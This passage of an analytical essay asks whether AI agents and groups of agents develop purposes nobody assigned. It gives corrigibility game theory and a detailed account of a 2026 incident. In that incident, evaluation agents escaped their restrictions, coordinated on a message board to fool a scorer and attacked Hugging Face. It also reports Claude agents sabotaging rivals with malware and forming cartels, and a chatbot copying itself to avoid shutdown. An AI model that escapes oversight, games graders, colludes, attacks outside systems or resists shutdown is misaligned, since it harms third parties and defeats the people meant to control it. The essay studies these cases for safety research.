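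On the economic question, Drexler argues that customers want results, which services can deliver without a general agent. But he also thought people would probably build general agents unless someone actively prevented it, because so many want to, so the two sides nearly agree on this point. The pressure they describe would lead people to assign broader goals and check the work less often, but people would still be choosing those goals, as when a company tells its AI to maximise shareholder value. The economic argument supports the prediction that agents will become common, but it supports the emergence of unassigned goals only indirectly, because fewer people would be in a position to notice them.

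### Correctable agents in an uncorrectable group

Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) prove in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* that the assistant as a whole might not wait for the manager's approval even if every part of it would. They call an agent corrigible if it does at least as well by waiting for a human's decision as by acting at once or switching itself off. Their model extends the game by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, in which a robot's uncertainty about what people want gives it a reason to wait.

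An earlier version of the paper by Agrawal and colleagues illustrates the problem with an example in which two countries' AI systems detect the same threat to undersea cables. Each system can act, wait for its government or switch off. The table gives the first system's payoffs, and the second system's payoffs are symmetric.

| First system's choice | If the second acts | If the second waits | If the second is off |
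|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Wait | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the other system off, each does better by waiting (5) than by acting (4), so each is corrigible alone. But if the other acts, each gets 3 by acting and 2 by waiting. Both acting is therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither can do better by changing its choice alone. Both waiting is another equilibrium, which gives each system 6. The group still counts as incorrigible because the definition requires every agent to be at least as well off waiting in every equilibrium. The example shows that individual corrigibility does not prevent the systems from acting, but it does not predict that they will.

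The two countries are rivals, whereas the parts of an office assistant work for the same client. The main model of Agrawal and colleagues removes the rivalry by giving two agents the same payoff. The agents choose at the same time and may disagree about how large the payoff will be, but each knows what the other believes. The value of both actions together depends only on the value of each alone, and the analysis excludes equilibria in which agents choose at random.

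The human in the model sees the true values but sometimes makes mistakes. For one agent with a plan of value u, the probability of approval is

P(approve) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u/β)),

where a larger β means more mistakes. If the agent's belief about u follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it is corrigible exactly when

|μ| ≤ σ² / (2β).

The formula sets an exact limit on how good or bad an agent can expect its plan to be and still wait.

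Suppose the assistant's coder wants to move the accounts to a new program, and the scheduler wants to move the monthly jobs to it. Each believes its change has an average value of 1 with a standard deviation of 2, and β is 1. The limit is then 2² / 2 = 2, so each would wait if the other were off. Waiting is worth about 1.21 to each, compared with 1 for acting.

If the values of the two changes add up, running both agents together changes nothing. The scheduler's change has the same value whether or not the manager approves the coder's, so it doesn't affect the coder's comparison. Agrawal and colleagues prove that when values add in this way, the group is corrigible if and only if each member is.

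Now suppose that making both changes is worth an extra 2, because everything then runs in one program. If the coder expects the scheduler to go ahead, the coder's change has an average value of 3, which is above the limit. Waiting is worth about 2.92, because the manager might refuse by mistake and lose the extra benefit. The scheduler can reason in the same way, so going ahead without approval is an equilibrium, even though each agent would have waited if acting alone.

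Agrawal and colleagues call the guarantee under addition "knife-edge". In the office example, both agents would still prefer to wait if the extra value were below 1, but agents closer to their limit would stop preferring to wait at a smaller value. The result depends on human error, because with a manager who never made mistakes, waiting would always be at least as good as acting, whatever the two changes were worth together.

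Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025), in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, had studied narrower cases in which agents can always ask a human for supervision. They worked out what a defending agent must believe about the game and about human rationality to remain corrigible when it faces an adversary. Both papers are mathematical, so they don't measure how often language-model agents reason this way. The office example also involves no new purpose, since the coder and the scheduler both want what is best for the office throughout, so a group's behaviour can escape correction even when the group has no goal of its own.

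### What would count as a goal of the group

An observer can apply Dennett's rule to a group as well as to a single machine. Predictions based on the supposed goal must be reliable in many different situations, including some whose outcomes no one would expect from the members' assigned tasks.

Suppose the assistant's scheduler copies client files to rented storage every night, and a cleaning script deletes any local file that has a copy elsewhere. After a week, the client files exist only on the rented storage. The office moves them back, and by the next morning they are gone from the office again. No part of the assistant has the task of keeping client data out of the office, but the assistant as a whole behaves as though it had that purpose.

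This is still a weak case. If the office closes the storage account, the copying fails, the cleaning script finds no copies and the files stay where they are. We can predict this from how the two jobs work, so assuming a goal adds nothing to the prediction, as with the lectern. The case would be much stronger if the files kept leaving by other routes. For example, the searcher might attach them to queries it sends to an outside service, and the cleaning script might treat the attachments as copies.

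The tester must also check whether a single member has the goal. If the planner's notes include a requirement that client data stay off site, and the planner opens a new account whenever the old one closes, the assistant's purpose belongs to the planner. Replacing the planner with one that has no such notes would end the behaviour. A group-level goal should survive the replacement of any one member with another that does the same assigned job, just as a termite colony keeps repairing its mound when individual termites die.

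When Hammond and colleagues published their report in February 2025, they knew of no reported case of this kind among advanced AI agents. Few people had looked for one, and the groups of agents available for study were much smaller than in 2026.

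## What large groups of agents did in 2026

A much larger group formed in July 2026, while OpenAI was measuring how well its models could break into software. Agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart got past their restrictions, organised themselves and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then let three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, examine the agents' messages and reasoning. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes an organisation that formed within days without anyone designing it. This is strong evidence that agents will create structures nobody asked for, but it is less clear whether these agents also acquired a purpose they hadn't been given.

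### What OpenAI assigned and what formed

From 7 July, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of security exercises. Each agent received one program with a known flaw and had to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. The instructions said that any other method would fail. By mistake, some of the exercises had no solution (roughly 30% to 40%, according to ExploitGym's creators).

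On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its exercise was impossible left a message asking others for ideas. It left the message on a shared service meant for installing software. The service became a message board, and within three hours 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. Most of the agents OpenAI had started never found the board.

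Within hours, the agents on the board worked out how to produce the flags without doing the exercises. But they had read ExploitGym's published description and believed that a scorer would also check how they got each flag, so they began joint projects to find a general way to fool the scorer. OpenAI's version ran no such check, and the flags alone would have passed.

About ten hours after the first message, a new agent arrived with the same exercise as the board's founder and a much larger budget, so it could do far more work before its run ended. The founder sent it a file of notes, and the new agent began giving out work. Wijk and colleagues estimate that this coordinator sent about 10% of all assignments on the board during its active periods. Of 30 agents picked at random, 9 had received work from it, directly or through other agents. Because the sample is small, the true share could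 be from about 15% to 50%. The coordinator's share of assignments fell from about 20% on 9 July to about 5% two days later, when other coordinators were directing the attack on Hugging Face.

The coordinator also appointed recruiters for experiments that could ruin the exercise of whichever agent ran them. The recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer.

Agents named owners for shared resources and used the words HOLD, STOP and VETO to avoid interfering with one another. In one case, a shared file disappeared while its owner was silent. A teammate with a copy announced a countdown, received no veto and restored the file, and the owner thanked it on returning. The rules worked less well when another agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead.

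Some practices spread by copying. An agent set up a personal mailbox on the board, but nobody wrote to it. Five hours later, a second agent had the same idea and told others how to use its mailbox. Other agents adopted the practice, and one later mailbox collected 124 entries. Agents also wrote background programs, including one that reported to the board at regular intervals so that others could tell when its author's environment had restarted.

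The agents had therefore started many subprocesses that nobody had requested, but they had not started other agents. Cotra, one of the three investigators, says in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ajeya Cotra* that they apparently had no permission to do so in the period she studied. The group grew only because agents that OpenAI had started found the board and joined. Cotra expects that if an agent had found an easy way to start more, it would have posted the method for the others. That would fit how they shared everything else.

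### How much the investigators could check

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had records of about 1,300 agents, and many of the records were millions of tokens long (tokens are the fragments of text a language model processes). This was too much to read in that time, so they left most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5% of the agents in the attack had run on the same model.

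The analysis agents made errors that the investigators sometimes noticed only much later. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose record they were reading. Wijk and colleagues warn that the resulting summaries may exaggerate how well the group coordinated. The message counts are fairly reliable because they come from a stored copy of the board. Claims about why agents acted depend more on the analysis agents' interpretation, although the investigators checked some of the quoted reasoning themselves.

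The other 95% of the attackers ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had locked away after the incident, so the investigators could not query it to find out what its agents would have done with solvable exercises or without a message board. Cotra thinks it mattered more that the exercises were impossible than that they were about computer security, partly because OpenAI had also seen an agent break its restrictions when given an impossible biology task. She says a proper test would require rerunning the whole set-up with other impossible tasks.

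The sample was also unusual. Agents usually found the board only if they were already looking for a way to cheat, so the 1,200 may have been readier to join such projects than the thousands that never saw it.

### Testing the shared projects for a lasting purpose

To apply the three tests, we need to know the parent goal, and there are two candidates. OpenAI assigned each agent to get a flag by exploiting a particular flaw. Most agents on the board were pursuing a passing score by any route that would look legitimate. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". In its technical report, OpenAI calls them a by-product of attempts to solve the evaluations. Both descriptions can be true, because the agents pursued the score and abandoned the work it was supposed to measure. They probably acquired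 this purpose in training, since the board's founder was already looking for ways to cheat before it wrote to anyone.

If the parent goal is a passing score, the completion test is inconclusive for these agents. They continued for days after they had flags that would have passed, but they did not know this, and missing information explains their persistence as well as a new purpose would. An agent's run also ended when it submitted its answer, so nobody could observe what it would do after passing. However, before submitting, some agents left scripts that would send the board information about the scorer after the agents had stopped. This information could help other agents but not the one that had written the script.

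Nobody told the agents to stop during those days, so the instruction test has no direct result. The closest evidence concerns a limit that had applied from the start. One agent noted that attacking outside systems was beyond the intended scope, but continued because its task was impossible and it saw "peers doing it". It knew about the limit, so missing information doesn't excuse what it did. This doesn't show that the agents would have ignored a new order, and they often obeyed orders from one another. For instance, one agent asked the group before emailing the owner of a private dataset to request access, and dropped the plan when another agent vetoed it.

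The coordinator treated the attack as a means to an end. It sent agents to find out whether Hugging Face's systems had any connection to the programs in the exercises. The agents found none, and the coordinator seemed to lose interest, but its record ends shortly afterwards, so it may have used up its budget.

Wijk and colleagues had their analysis agents sort the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. An agent could have more than one reason.

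| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program in the exercise | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

The investigators did not have time to check this sorting in detail, but only large errors in it would change the overall picture. Almost all the agents wanted something that could help them pass. The 66 that sought infrastructure or login details also fit the argument about shared means, because those resources are useful for many goals. These figures favour the view that the group had new subprocesses and subgoals but kept its old purpose.

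The best evidence against that view comes from the harm test, in which some agents risked failing their own exercises to help the group. One of them still had a very large budget when others urged it to end its run for an experiment. It hesitated, then reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." It had already seen its flag by a forbidden route and, like many agents on the board, believed the scorer would fail it whatever it did, so by its own estimate it was giving up very little.

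A simple calculation shows how much concern for others such a choice requires. Suppose an agent thinks it has a 2% chance of passing. An experiment would reduce this to zero but raise the chances of 200 other agents by one percentage point each. If the agent cares only about its own score, it refuses. If it values each other agent's pass at a fraction w of its own, it accepts when

200 × 0.01 × w > 0.02,

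which means when w is above 0.01. An agent with a 60% chance of passing would accept only if w were above 0.3. So the volunteers who thought they had already failed may have cared about the others only slightly.

This would also explain the refusals. The agent that first proposed leaving scripts to report on the scorer later prepared a more ambitious script. It estimated that the script might have a more than 20% chance of spoiling its result, for little benefit, and deleted it minutes before submitting. Cotra told the Dwarkesh Podcast that the altruism was "not absolute". Agents would accept a loss to bring the others a large benefit, but often not a small one.

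The agents' instructions did not tell them to give even a small weight to other agents' results. The investigators also saw no sign of agents leaving the shared work to others while they worked on their own exercises. The original purpose of passing one's own test therefore doesn't explain everything the agents did.

### Where the willingness to help came from

This willingness may have come from training rather than from the group. OpenAI trained the internal model partly for persistence and for collaboration between agents. The research strategist Will Anderson writes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that OpenAI believes training models as sub-agents, which take their work from a coordinating agent, played an important part in making them defer to one another. An agent with this habit might treat a request on the board like an assignment from its usual coordinator.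 Before agreeing to one risky experiment, an agent reasoned, "We should obey collective." The habit would then resemble collecting keys after they have stopped being useful, because training rewarded deference where it helped with the task and the agents kept deferring when it put their own tasks at risk.

They may also have learned to use message boards during training. In May, an agent in a training run needed a file it could not reach, so it left a note asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and began to write their own. OpenAI trained the internal model while this earlier board existed. Its investigation also found evidence that training may have accidentally reinforced some of the behaviour behind the incident, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

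Cotra agrees that training probably rewarded parts of what the agents did, but she argues that it cannot have rewarded the whole plan, because they had never attacked Hugging Face in training. She thinks they combined learned habits with a general ability to plan. She considers their motives more worrying than those behind the cheating researchers had seen six months earlier. A typical cheat then took minutes, or at most hours, whereas these agents worked on projects that lasted days. They also improved their internet access because it might be useful to the group, often without a specific use in mind.

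A more modest reading is that the agents were only trying very hard to complete a task, and that they talked, recruited and attacked to that end. This explains most of the reasons in the table. It also explains why impossible exercises led to so much activity, since a persistent agent with an impossible task has no natural stopping point. It does not explain the scripts and experiments that could help only other agents, but a habit of deference learned in sub-agent training could explain those.

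Persistence and deference together explain nearly everything the investigators reported, without assuming that a purpose arose in the group. The deference is still concerning, because if agents will put a group's project before their assigned task, they might do the same for a project with a much worse aim. One way to test this would be to put similar agents on a board where the shared project could not affect anyone's score, and see whether they still gave up their own work for it.

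Another would be to compare models from different companies. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in August 2026 that instances of Anthropic's Mythos 5 had used public code repositories to coordinate across separate test runs. Anderson thinks that case is less serious than OpenAI's. He thinks Anthropic probably trains sub-agents in a similar way, and that confirming this would help show how easily such behaviour emerges from different kinds of training.

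### Anthropic's experiments with groups

The agents in July had compatible goals, since one agent passing did not prevent another from passing. Anderson describes an experiment in which Anthropic tested incompatible goals. Several Claude agents worked in a shared codebase with slightly different goals. For example, two agents had to convert the code into different programming languages. The agents often tried to stop or shut down their rivals, and some escalated to sabotage with increasingly aggressive malware that copied itself.

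Nobody had assigned sabotage, so the malware was a new subprocess with a new subgoal. But it still served the assigned conversion, because a rival agent was undoing that work. Someone could test whether sabotage had become a lasting purpose by removing the rival and seeing whether the agent continued. Together with the July incident, the experiment suggests that whether agents cooperate or fight depends on whether other agents' success helps or obstructs their task. The comparison is only suggestive, since the models came from different companies.

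In a second experiment, Anthropic compared a coordinated group of agents searching for security flaws with agents that searched independently, each in its own section of the code. The group and the independent agents found similar numbers of flaws for the same number of tokens. Coordination itself therefore added little on this task, and a bigger group would find more flaws mainly because it used more computing time.

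Anderson expects coordination to help more in real attacks, where one agent can tell another what to look for and many can act before the defenders respond. Coordination also had an advantage in the July incident because some experiments risked ending the run of the agent that carried them out. An agent working alone would have learned nothing from such an experiment, but others could use the result when agents shared a board. Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even with a very long run. However, they never saw the group find a general way past the scorer, and they could not tell how much of the coordination was useful.

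Anthropic also has evidence that training can change how agents treat one another. In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation in which agents run competing businesses, Claude models lied, threatened rivals and formed illegal cartels. Anthropic attributed this behaviour to training on business tasks and training to resist hostile agents. When it left this training out for Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared. Other differences between the models may have contributed, but this is better evidence about causes than the July incident because Anthropic changed the training and saw a different result.

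### Do groups move towards more ambitious goals?

Anderson argues that groups of agents outside human control will tend to have more ambitious goals than the agents that form them. He gives three reasons, which he calls formation, drift and selection.

The argument from formation is that an agent with an ambitious goal needs more resources, so it is more likely to fail alone and look for help. In July, agents mostly looked for others after getting stuck, but their goal of passing a test was not ambitious, and they got stuck because their exercises were impossible.

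Suppose 1,000 agents have modest goals and 10 have ambitious ones. If 35% of the modest goals turn out to be impossible and 90% of the ambitious agents get stuck, then 350 modest agents and 9 ambitious ones look for help. Ambitious agents make up 1% of the population and 2.5% of the group that forms, so they are overrepresented but still a small minority. Now suppose more capable agents can achieve all but 1% of the modest goals alone. Only 10 modest agents get stuck, and if 9 ambitious agents still get stuck, they make up almost half the group. This is why Anderson expects the effect to become stronger as agents improve. The effect also depends on the number of impossible tasks, since each one adds agents with modest goals to the group.

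Anderson describes the argument from drift as more speculative. The argument is that if agents in a group occasionally acquire new goals, those with ambitious goals will want more influence over the others and so will try harder to spread their goals. He admits that the July group gives no example, because it stayed focused on an unambitious goal, which he took to be getting the answers to the exercises. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents could already produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn about the scorer, but on both accounts the agents were aiming to pass a test.

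The means became far more ambitious. On 8 July, one agent was asking for ideas about one exercise, and by 11 July hundreds were attacking another company. The group's subgoals had grown but its purpose had not, a difference that the scale of the activity alone would not reveal. Anderson also says it is unclear whether ambitious goals spread more easily than modest ones after accounting for how often agents try to spread them. Five days of evidence from one group cannot settle this.

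He argues from selection that anything that removes such groups will leave the most persistent ones. OpenAI wiped the earlier message board on 6 July without realising what it was, and agents had built a new one by 8 July. But the agent that founded the main July board had an impossible exercise and discovered for itself that it could leave messages, so it was not continuing the old board. Training may have made this discovery more likely, but the wipe did not select the more persistent of two competing groups.

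Later agents reused material from the July board. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found tools and access keys that the earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain control of a system. This is a kind of inheritance, but nothing in the incident shows that one variant survived better than another.

Anderson also assumes that groups that survive by being persistent and hard to detect will be more ambitious. But a backup job can survive for years because nobody notices it, without ever gaining a purpose beyond making copies.

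## What a machine with no history of survival could want

Animals also exist because their ancestors survived long enough to breed, but unlike an old backup job, they have purposes such as finding food and escaping danger. An AI system has no such ancestors. Some writers conclude that it will have no drive to survive or dominate unless somebody builds one in. Others conclude that it cannot have purposes of its own, however purposeful its behaviour looks.

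### The argument from evolution

In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, the psychologist Steven Pinker argues that fears of an AI takeover confuse intelligence with motivation. He defines intelligence as the ability to use new means to reach a goal, so the goal has to come from somewhere else. Human goals came from natural selection, a competitive process, so human reasoning comes "bundled with goals such as dominating rivals and amassing resources".

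In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun argue that animals have survival instincts because natural selection favoured animals that had them. AI systems did not evolve this way, so they never needed such an instinct, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set. Zador and LeCun support this by comparing species. Orangutans are among the most intelligent animals, but they live mostly alone and the females do not seek dominance. Female Asian elephants cooperate in groups without clear hierarchies, while the males fight over mates.

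The comparison is fair evidence that intelligence does not produce a drive to dominate. It can't be used to judge whether intelligence produces a drive to survive, because every animal in it tries to stay alive, including the cooperative elephants.

The usual reply is that staying in operation can be a subgoal of some other task. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces a public exchange about the article. In that exchange, Russell illustrated this reply with a coffee-fetching robot in a simplified world, where a person might switch the robot off and the robot can press a button to disable that person first. If only fetching coffee earns a reward, the best plan includes pressing the button, and no instinct or emotion is involved. Zador answered that a real robot would face retaliation, so attacking people would rarely be its best plan.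 LeCun added that the robot's interest in self-preservation disappears once it has delivered the coffee, and that subgoals are much weaker drives than hardwired ones.

We can check both answers with the earlier example of the office assistant. Its planner expected a value of 60 from working on the accounts, and would get nothing if someone switched it off first. In March it would therefore give up anything worth less than 60 to stay on. In April, with the accounts filed and no other task ahead, it would give up nothing. A planner that also placed a value of 10 on staying on for its own sake would give up as much as 70 in March and 10 in April.

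In March the subgoal is the stronger of this second planner's two reasons, so LeCun's claim that such subgoals are weaker is wrong as a general rule. He is right about the end of the task, and Russell's reply does not refute that part of the argument from evolution. Unlike an animal, which avoids danger even when it has nothing left to do, a machine that stays on only to complete a task need not protect itself once the task is done.

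In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry similarly contrasts the drives of evolved creatures, which hold in every context and involve a sense of self, with the narrow, context-dependent targets of software. Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't* also describes the goals of properly designed AI systems as conditional and externally controlled.

Much depends on whether the AI is "properly designed". LeCun compared an AI without safeguards to a car without brakes and asked why anyone would build one. When he mentioned that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks, Russell replied that the company had evidently given a very powerful system the wrong objective. Finishing a task also gives less protection than it seems to, because an assistant in daily use nearly always has another task ahead. And if Hendrycks is right about competition between AI systems, selection could eventually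 give AI the history of survival that Zador and LeCun say it lacks.

### The argument from precarious life

Pinker explains purpose as a kind of control, in which a system acts to reduce the difference between its current state and a goal state. This is close to Minsky's difference-engine. The philosopher Hans Jonas denied that such a mechanism is enough for a purpose, and *Enactive artificial intelligence* (Froese and Ziemke, 2009) builds his objection into an argument about AI.

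An observer can describe a thermostat as trying to keep a room warm, but a person chose the temperature, so the goal is extrinsic, meaning it comes from outside the system. A system has an intrinsic goal only if it generates the goal itself. Jonas considered a torpedo that steers towards its target. It has sensors, a motor and feedback between them, but he held that it lacks a "center of concern" for which hitting or missing would matter.

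An engineer might give a machine a stake in what it does by giving it needs. Froese and Ziemke discuss a robot with inputs for hunger and thirst that affect what it does. They think this only makes the path from sensors to motors more complicated. The label "thirst" means something to the engineer, but the robot has no more of a stake in drinking than it had before.

A torpedo exists whether it is running or at rest, but an organism has to keep rebuilding itself through metabolism or it stops existing. Because an organism's existence depends on what it does and can end at any moment, Jonas attributed to it a minimal concern to carry on being. Its other purposes are its own because they matter to that concern. Froese and Ziemke conclude that AI systems, which carry on existing whatever they do, have nothing to be concerned about. They quote the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo, who wrote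 that we can say a robot cares about what it is doing only in a figurative sense.

A candle flame also exists only while it keeps burning, yet nobody thinks a flame has concerns. Froese and Ziemke can answer this objection because they require adaptivity as well as self-production. A bacterium can respond to worsening conditions by moving towards food, whereas a flame burns until its wax runs out. It is harder to explain why dependence on activity should create a concern, when it might create only a need for activity. Froese and Ziemke concede in a footnote that their claim does not follow by logical necessity, and they ask readers to judge it by how well it fits a wider theory of life and mind.

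Survival also explains only some of what living things pursue. Pacific salmon, for example, swim upriver to breed and then die. Froese later qualified the link between life and mind in *Breathing new life into cognitive science*, arguing that mind is rooted in life only if social interaction also partly constitutes our cognitive abilities.

It's also unclear which software counts as precarious. The assistant's program is a file, which, like the torpedo, continues to exist when it isn't running. A running copy of its searcher exists only while it runs. Suppose the office made each copy earn the rent for its own computer, and deleted any copy that fell behind. Such a copy would have to keep acting in order to exist, but unlike a cell, which produces its own membrane, it would not produce the computer it runs on. Froese and Ziemke would probably deny that it had purposes of its own, but the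 office would still have to deal with a program that acted persistently to earn its rent.

Froese and Ziemke's argument is therefore about who a machine's goals belong to, and it gives little reason to expect the machine to behave harmlessly. They say the missing feature may not matter for engineering. Their aim was to build better scientific models of natural minds.

### Machines with something to lose

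In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed giving machines the missing feature. Homeostasis is the regulation of the body's internal conditions, such as temperature, within the limits that keep an organism alive. According to Man and Damasio, animals with minds experience the state of their bodies as feelings, which help them judge what to do. Researchers usually define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals. Man and Damasio asked whose goals these are, and argued that an intelligent machine should have self-preservation as a goal of its own, above its other goals.

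Engineers normally make robots tough, but this proposal requires a body that can be harmed. Man and Damasio suggested soft materials with sensors throughout, so that the robot could detect damage and relate it to what it saw and heard. Objects would then matter to the robot according to how they affected its body. Man and Damasio expected this to produce an equivalent of feeling and to help the robot cope with unfamiliar surroundings.

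The proposal falls short of Jonas's standard. A soft robot still exists when it is switched off, so its existence does not depend on its activity. A sensor that registers a tear might also be just another labelled input, like the robot's thirst. Man and Damasio can reply that this input signals a real danger to the body, which the robot needs in order to act. Whether that is enough for feeling is an open question, and the robot's behaviour alone would not settle it.

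The consequences for behaviour are easier to predict. If self-preservation ranks above the robot's other goals, it still has a reason to keep operating after it finishes a task. Man and Damasio would be deliberately building in the survival goal that Zador and LeCun say machines lack. Because its designers chose that goal, the robot would not be an example of a machine with a purpose that nobody assigned.

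### Purposes that come from selection or prediction

Dennett's rule is based on successful prediction and doesn't require a body or survival. He also directly challenged the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic goals in *Evolution, Error, and Intentionality* (1987).

Dennett argued that if derived goals are not real goals, then people have no real goals either. Suppose a person who wants to live in the twenty-fifth century sleeps in a freezing capsule until then, and builds a robot to carry the capsule around and keep it safe. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger and deal with other robots in conditions that nobody can foresee, so it must form many of its own plans. Its goals are still derived, because the sleeper's wishes explain why it exists. Human goals are derived in the same sense, since natural selection built our bodies as carriers for genes.

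A defender of Jonas can reply that the robot would still exist if it stopped, while a human would not. That is true, but the reply depends on the disputed premise that this difference is what matters.

The philosopher Ruth Millikan, by contrast, thought history matters more than present behaviour. In *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), she argued that a thing's proper function is what its ancestors did that explains why more of its kind came to exist. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because pumping kept earlier hearts, and the animals that had them, in existence. A thing can fail to perform its function. Almost no sperm cell fertilises an egg, but that is still what sperm are for. On this view, selection can give a function to something that feels nothing and has no stake in the outcome.

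Training resembles selection in that some settings inside the model are there now because they led to reward. The resemblance is incomplete because training mostly adjusts one model step by step, while Millikan's account starts from things that get copied. The hyperagents fit her account better because their versions had descendants.

Even if training does confer functions, a function may differ from a purpose in the sense used here. On a straightforward reading of Millikan, the CoinRun agent's function is to get the coin, so it is malfunctioning when it runs past the coin. By Dennett's rule, its purpose is to reach the far right, because attributing that goal to it predicts its behaviour. Millikan's account is useful for identifying what the developers' reward selected for and when something has gone wrong, but an observer needs Dennett's rule to predict what the agent will do next.

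Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil also treat history as central, but they mean the individual's history. By their definition, a single-celled organism is not an agent, even though it keeps itself alive, because its reaction to light seems to depend entirely on what kind of organism it is and not on anything it has learned. Jonas considers the same organism a clear case of a being with a concern of its own. An AI office assistant with a long memory comes closer to meeting Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil's standard than Jonas's.

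### Any intelligence, almost any goal

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom claimed that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. This claim, on which Drexler relied, implies that even if purposes can come from something other than survival, a clever machine need not work out for itself what is worth wanting. Bostrom called it the orthogonality thesis. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, as on a graph with intelligence along one axis and goals along the other, where nearly every point represents a possible agent.

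The office assistant's planner illustrates why this is plausible. It generates plans, predicts their results and scores the results by the state of the accounts. If someone replaced the scoring rule with one that counted paperclips, the planner could generate plans and predict their results as well as before. Bostrom allowed exceptions. A very simple system could not represent a complicated goal, and a system whose goal was to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long. Some philosophers reject the thesis because they think a fully rational being would recognise moral truths and act on them. Bostrom replied that by intelligence he meant only skill at prediction, planning and means-end reasoning, which a being could have without being fully rational in these philosophers' sense.

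Pinker's claim that goals are "extraneous" to intelligence is nearly the same as Bostrom's thesis, but Pinker uses it to reassure people and Bostrom used it to warn them. Each is partly right, because a very intelligent machine could have no desire to dominate people and no concern for them either. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, add that two equally intelligent entities could have entirely different aims, or one might have none and do nothing.

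None of this shows which goals are likely. To estimate that, we have to look at how people make the machine. An assistant that pursues paperclips is possible, but a developer who trains an assistant on bookkeeping has no particular reason to expect that goal. Bostrom suggested that we might predict an AI's goals from what competent designers intended, from a human mind that served as its template, or from the subgoals that help with many goals.

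### Where the purposes could come from

Today's assistants have at least three likely sources of purpose, and developers could add intrinsic motivation as a fourth. These sources differ in when they would give the system a reason, or at least a tendency, to keep itself running.

| Source | Example in the office assistant | When it would favour staying in operation |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned objective | Finish the accounts by 31 March | Until the accounts are done, if the planner looks ahead |
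| Rewards in training | A habit of making backups, because backups accompanied success | Whenever a situation resembles those in which staying on helped to earn reward |
| Human writing | Acting as a threatened character in a story would | When the situation resembles such a story |
| Intrinsic motivation | A reward for having more control | As long as there is any control to lose |

Training on human writing weakens the argument from evolution in a way that few people considered in 2019. A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, nearly all of it by people or about them. Learning that trapped people try to escape helps it predict what a trapped character will do next. The model never had to survive, but the ancestors of the people who wrote the text did, and the text reflects the purposes they passed down. It also includes many stories about computers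 that refuse to be switched off.

Learning to predict a purpose is different from acquiring it. A language model's training text includes stories about martyrs, cowards and people who retire happily, and the model can continue any of them. Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds argued in *Role play with large language models* (2023) that we should think of a chatbot as playing a character, or a range of possible characters. They warned that a system playing a character with a survival instinct can still do real harm if it can send emails or move money. After the model has learned to predict text, developers train it further, which makes some characters much more likely than others.

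It is therefore hard to tell which source is behind a given case. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), a journalist examines a test from which the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton concluded that chatbots "want to survive like we do". The researchers instructed the chatbot to promote renewable energy at all costs. They then gave it a company email explaining that the chatbot was being shut down because the company no longer wanted that goal, and describing how the chatbot could copy itself to a new server. When the journalist asked Hinton whether Anthropic's Claude has a survival instinct, he answered with the argument from subgoals.

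That argument fits the test, since a shutdown would have defeated the chatbot's goal. But the email also reads like the opening of a familiar kind of story, with both a threat and a means of escape, and the chatbot may have been continuing that story. Researchers could separate these explanations by changing one thing at a time. If the chatbot still copied itself after an email saying that the energy goal was complete, the subgoal would not explain the copying. If it did not copy itself when the original facts arrived in a dull maintenance log, the story would be the better explanation.

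### Intrinsic motivation and empowerment

An intrinsic motivation is a reward that designers build into an agent for something other than an outside task. One version rewards surprise, so the agent explores whatever it cannot yet predict. Yuri Burda and colleagues found in 2018 that a television with unpredictable pictures slowed such an agent's exploration of a maze, because the agent could keep getting reward by watching it. Its reward had led it to pursue a purpose that nobody intended.

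Empowerment rewards control instead. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced it in 2005 as a measure of how much an agent's actions can affect what it will later observe. In its basic form, the empowerment of a state s is

E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s),

where A is the agent's action or series of actions and S′ is the later state. I is the mutual information between them, which is the number of bits that knowing one gives about the other. The maximum is over all the ways of choosing actions, so empowerment measures the control available to the agent and not what it does with it.

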